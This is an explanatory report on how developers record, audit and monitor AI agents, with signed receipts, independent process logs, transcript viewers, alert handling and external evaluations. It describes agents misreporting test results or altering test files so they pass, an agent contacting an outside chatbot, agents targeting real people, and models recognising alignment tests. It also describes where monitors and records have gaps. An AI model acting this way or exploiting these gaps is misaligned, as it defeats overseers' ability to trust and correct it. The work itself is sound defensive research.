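Container resets and missing timestamps hampered the investigation of the July incident at OpenAI. A recorder outside the container could have prevented both problems by timestamping each entry with its own clock and immediately sending the entry to separate storage.

Suppose a reset returns a container from its state after call 240 to its state after call 200. If software inside the container numbers the calls, the next call is numbered 201 again, and its record may replace the original. A recorder outside the container numbers that call 241 and records the reset to the state after call 200, so an investigator can read both histories. The recorder can also write one entry before each call starts and another when it ends. If the system crashes in between, the log will show a start entry with no matching end entry.

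Signatures can protect these entries in transit and in storage. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) proposes that the software running an agent's tools issue exactly one signed receipt for each call. The receipt contains the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results and the time. Changing any of these invalidates the signature.

A program then compares the agent's statements with the receipts. If the agent says a search returned 5 results and the receipt records 3, the program reports a mismatch. It can also detect calls the agent invented, which have no receipt, and calls the agent left out, which have a receipt that its account never refers to. To check statements about content, the program extracts facts such as names, prices and dates using fixed rules written for each tool. These rules work better for a search of an email account than for a script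 that prints several pages of free text.

Most omissions are innocent, because an agent that summarizes 300 calls in a paragraph has to leave out nearly all of them. Developers therefore need rules about which omissions matter, such as not reporting a test run that failed after the last edit.

The signing key must also be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that could use it could issue valid receipts for calls that never happened. A company that runs both the agent and its tools could do the same. *Notarized Agents* (2026) addresses this by having the receiver of an action attest to it. If an agent books a flight, the airline's system would sign the receipt. This requires the airline's cooperation, and it doesn't work for changes to a file on the agent's own machine, which have no outside receiver. The Internet Engineering Task Force has draft standards for signed receipts, which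 could make cooperation easier if companies adopt them.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines tamper-evident audit trails for long runs with entries on a blockchain. The blockchain entries serve the same purpose as the hashes Surety published in the newspaper.

Signing should take little storage or computing power. A receipt with two 32-byte hashes, a 64-byte signature and 150 bytes of other details takes up 278 bytes, so a run with 10,000 tool calls needs less than 3 megabytes. If 1,000 agents each make one call a second, the system needs 1,000 signatures a second, which even Crosby and Wallach's 2009 prototype could have handled on one processor core.

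### Viewers that show what is missing

A viewer should show stored text without letting that text control the display. Invisible characters should appear as labels, and formatting instructions in a tool's output should appear as ordinary text. The viewer should also show whether a passage came from the model, the executor or another agent, in a part of the screen that the passage can't affect.

If a tool printed 90,000 characters and the transcript contains only 30,000 of them, the transcript viewer should show that 60,000 are missing and mark where the cut is. It should link to the full output if anyone kept it. If nobody did, a hash of the full output still lets an investigator verify a copy that turns up later. AI monitors need the same notices, since software may shorten a long transcript before a monitor reads it. A monitor that returns a verdict of "nothing suspicious" should also list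 the parts it didn't receive.

Developers can test most of this with little effort. They can prepare a file with unusual characters and cuts in known places, open it in the viewer, and check that every such character and cut is visible.

Transcript length is a harder problem. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an open-source tool from AISI on an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 650 hours to read. The tool places recorded events, token use, subagent activity and AI-written labels on a single timeline, and a reviewer can click from any label to the turns it describes. In the demonstration, the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing a manuscript, and did little sustained work on generating hypotheses.

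Pilditch and colleagues also worried that an analyst with an AI assistant can interpret the same transcript in many ways, which makes the results hard for others to repeat. Transect therefore stores the task description and the list of possible labels in a reusable file, and users specify the AI model separately. A second team can run the same analysis with a different model and see whether the labels change.

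The links let a reviewer reject a wrong label, but they don't help find passages that should have been labeled but weren't. To look for those, reviewers can read a random sample of unlabeled turns. If they read 100 and find nothing important, up to about 3% of the unlabeled turns could still be important. Finding nothing in 300 lowers that figure to about 1%. Transect also works from the transcript, so a spoofed output would appear on its timeline like any other.

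### Comparing three records of one test run

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed a bug by editing one file. Its transcript shows all 400 tests in the suite passing. The developer has two other sources of evidence.

The first defense is a process record, captured outside the agent's reach and stored on another machine. It lists the programs that started, the files they changed and each program's exit status, the number it returns to report success or failure. The second defense is a check of the final state, in which a separate scorer compares the project's files with the originals and reruns the tests in a clean copy.

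| Transcript | Process record | Final state | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 tests passed | Test program ran and reported success | One file changed, 400 tests pass | The records agree |
| 400 tests passed | No test program started | One file changed, 400 tests pass | The transcript entry is false or the process record has a gap, although the repair works |
| 400 tests passed | Test program ran and reported failure | One file changed, 397 tests pass | Something altered the output, or the viewer showed it wrongly |
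| 400 tests passed | Test files changed before the run and changed back afterward | One file changed, 397 tests pass | A passing state affected the result |
| No test run | Test program ran and reported failure | One file changed, 397 tests pass | The transcript has a gap |

In the second row, a scorer that checked only the final state would accept the work without detecting that the transcript might be unreliable. In the fourth row, only the process record shows why the tests passed earlier, because the project's files look normal at the end and the transcript may show only the name of the script that changed them.

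None of these disagreements proves that the agent meant to deceive anyone. The process recorder may have lost an event, or a service that was already running may have run the tests without starting a new program. An investigator can check whether other events from the same minute are also missing, which would make a fault in the recorder more likely.

The comparison fails if all the sources share a weakness. If the repaired program gives the right answers only for the 400 tests, every record indicates that the repair works. The same happens if a faulty setting makes the test program report success whenever it skips a test. If the agent copies a file to another company's server, the copying leaves no trace in the final state of the project, and the process record may show the connection but not what the agent sent.

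Suppose each of the three sources has a 5% chance of missing a false claim. If the chances are independent, all three miss it once in 8,000 cases (0.05³). But if a common fault makes all three miss it in 1% of cases, the rate rises to about one in 99. A fourth source with the same fault would hardly help. The developer would gain more by moving the process recorder to separate hardware, or by having someone who hasn't seen the agent's code write extra tests.

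### From an alert to a stopped run

Comparing records also produces false alarms. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent tasks a day with 300 tool calls each, and its process recorder loses one call in 10,000. About 3% of the tasks will have at least one call with no matching process, which means about 296 false alarms a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 49 hours a day. If one task a day did contain a false entry, reviewers would have to find it among almost 300 others. If the recorder lost only one call in a million, there would be about three false alarms a day. A recorder that loses very few calls is therefore worth a slightly larger slowdown.

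Reviewers also have to act in time. In an OpenAI report that Rein links to, an agent contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run 2.5 hours after that. An agent that acts every five seconds could take 180 actions in the first 15 minutes and another 1,800 in the 2.5 hours. Letting a harmless run continue may be reasonable, but a serious case would need a faster response.

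One defense is to pause the agent automatically and let a person decide whether it may continue. A pause is easy to undo, so a company can trigger it on weaker evidence than it would require to end a run. But pausing doesn't undo a message the agent has already sent, and it may not stop other programs the agent has started.

*Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance published in November 2026, advises organizations to practice emergency shutdowns and make sure operators can isolate systems. It also recommends limited permissions and credentials that expire quickly and that staff can revoke. It warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance covers tests of agents' cybersecurity skills and doesn't apply to agents that companies use in ordinary operations.

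AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations after the July incident. By October 1 it had restricted agents' internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its evaluations. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it, so the restrictions may make some tests less realistic, which is acceptable for an evaluator whose agents have already targeted real people.

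### How monitorability is changing

These defenses mostly protect the record of what an agent did. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues concluded in *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026) that monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight but isn't sufficient. It works when a harmful action is obviously incriminating, such as deleting a company's backups without permission. But if an agent designs an experiment with a subtle flaw, even a perfect record of its actions may look like ordinary research.

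The report draws on 25 expert interviews and a literature review. It describes the chain of thought as the most informative evidence monitors currently have, but says it is under significant pressure. It identifies more than 20 ways oversight could get worse. For example, future models might reason in internal states that people can't read, or store memories in a form other than text. Methods that examine a model's internal activations might eventually compensate, but they are not yet mature enough.

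Some of the experts were less worried than others. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists several disagreements, including whether action monitoring would be enough to prevent harm if developers combined it with controls that block or reverse suspicious actions. The answer depends largely on the work that agents do. A company can reverse a suspicious database change if it notices in time, but would have more trouble reversing a decision based on bad research.

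In December Taylor and colleagues confirmed that monitorability was declining. One concern is that models increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in an AISI evaluation, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Considering this possibility doesn't necessarily change a model's behavior, but as with Volkswagen's cars, good results are less reassuring when the product can recognize the test. Developers therefore also need reliable records of ordinary use.

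Some of these losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely measure many of the properties involved. AISI also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. A developer could start by repeating the same planted-incident test with each new model.

### Privacy and storage

A complete record of an agent's work includes the information that people gave it. AgentSight reads the decrypted conversation with the model, which in a company might contain customers' details, unreleased code and passwords. A separate store of such records is a valuable target for thieves, and it may also let managers watch employees in ways that have little to do with agent safety.

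A company can delete a tool's output after a set period and keep only its hash in the signed receipt. If someone later produces a copy, the hash shows whether it is genuine. But a hash alone offers little privacy for short or predictable data. A ten-digit phone number has only 10 billion possible values, so a computer can quickly hash all of them and find the match. The recorder can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, storing that value with the output, and deleting both together.

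The amount of storage needed depends on how much detail is logged. At about 4 bytes per token, the text of Transect's 13-million-token example takes up around 52 megabytes. Logs of system calls can be far larger. In one test of OmniLog, it used an average of 56 bytes per call, and auditd used 335. At those sizes, a machine making 10,000 calls a second would add 48 gigabytes a day to its log with OmniLog and 289 gigabytes with auditd.

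Most operators will probably want to keep some records longer than others. Signed receipts are small enough to keep for years, while a company might delete detailed system logs after a few weeks unless a run is under investigation. An investigation could then begin after the relevant logs are gone. AISI's audit of its past tests, for instance, could have reached back much further than a few weeks.

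### Legal duties and voluntary standards

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically. The logs have to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. Companies that supply these systems and organizations that use them must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months.

Under the original law, these duties were to begin on August 2, 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for most systems, and August 2, 2028 at the latest for AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws.

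The duties have limited relevance to the incidents of 2026. The high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, so it would not normally include a coding agent or an internal research test. The article on logging also doesn't require independent capture or tamper-evident storage. A supplier could therefore comply with logs that record every required event, even if an agent with enough access could alter them.

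Britain's AISI plans to work with AI companies on best practices that could later inform technical standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute does not intend to impose requirements. A voluntary approach can keep up with rapid technical change, but the companies with the weakest records have the least reason to take part.

### Trust in the operator

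Independent capture protects a record from the agent, but the company that runs the agent usually controls the recorder, the storage and the monitors. To check whether the monitoring works, outsiders depend on what the company lets them see.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report from August, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed only minor wording and some of their methodology after its comments.

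Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. They expect different terms for future work, since Anthropic has announced broader access for independent evaluators.

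OpenAI has let METR test its internal monitoring directly. The pilot exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). A good stress test is supposed to find flaws, so this doesn't show that OpenAI's monitoring is worse than that of companies that haven't been tested this way.

Apollo Research wants to make such tests more systematic. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo proposes that developers make specific safety claims and that evaluators working inside the company try to verify or disprove them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies this approach to monitors. It proposes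 six claims, including coverage (monitors operate wherever the developer uses agents internally), capability (the monitors would detect an agent operating outside the developer's control) and trust (the monitors themselves are trustworthy).

An evaluator could test coverage by choosing agent runs at random from the company's records of computer use and checking whether a monitor read each one. The sample shouldn't come from the monitoring system's own list, which would leave out the unmonitored runs. Even if a monitor had read all 50 runs in a sample, up to about 6% of all runs could still be unmonitored. Such a test might have exposed the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of research tests before July.

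Trust is harder to test, particularly because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. An agent and a monitor based on the same model may share blind spots, a risk that the investigators of the OpenAI incident also faced. A developer can compare the monitor's verdicts with those of another company's model, but must then either share sensitive transcripts with that company or run the other model internally.

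In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the OpenAI incident, doubts that the field is ready for this kind of verification. Writing in a personal capacity, she says that companies don't usually make standardized claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or refute. There is also no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Her objection applies more to capability and trust, for which evaluators would first have to agree on a test, than to coverage, which they can count. Apollo's proposal could help with the lack of standardized claims by asking companies to state their claims precisely.

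A pilot at OpenAI will test some of these ideas. Six Apollo staff members will spend four months inside the company examining whether models try to subvert controls on themselves or their successors, and whether the related reasoning would be detectable. OpenAI limited their access but agreed that they can explain those limits publicly, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Readers can then distinguish a finding that no subversion occurred from one based only on the records Apollo could see.
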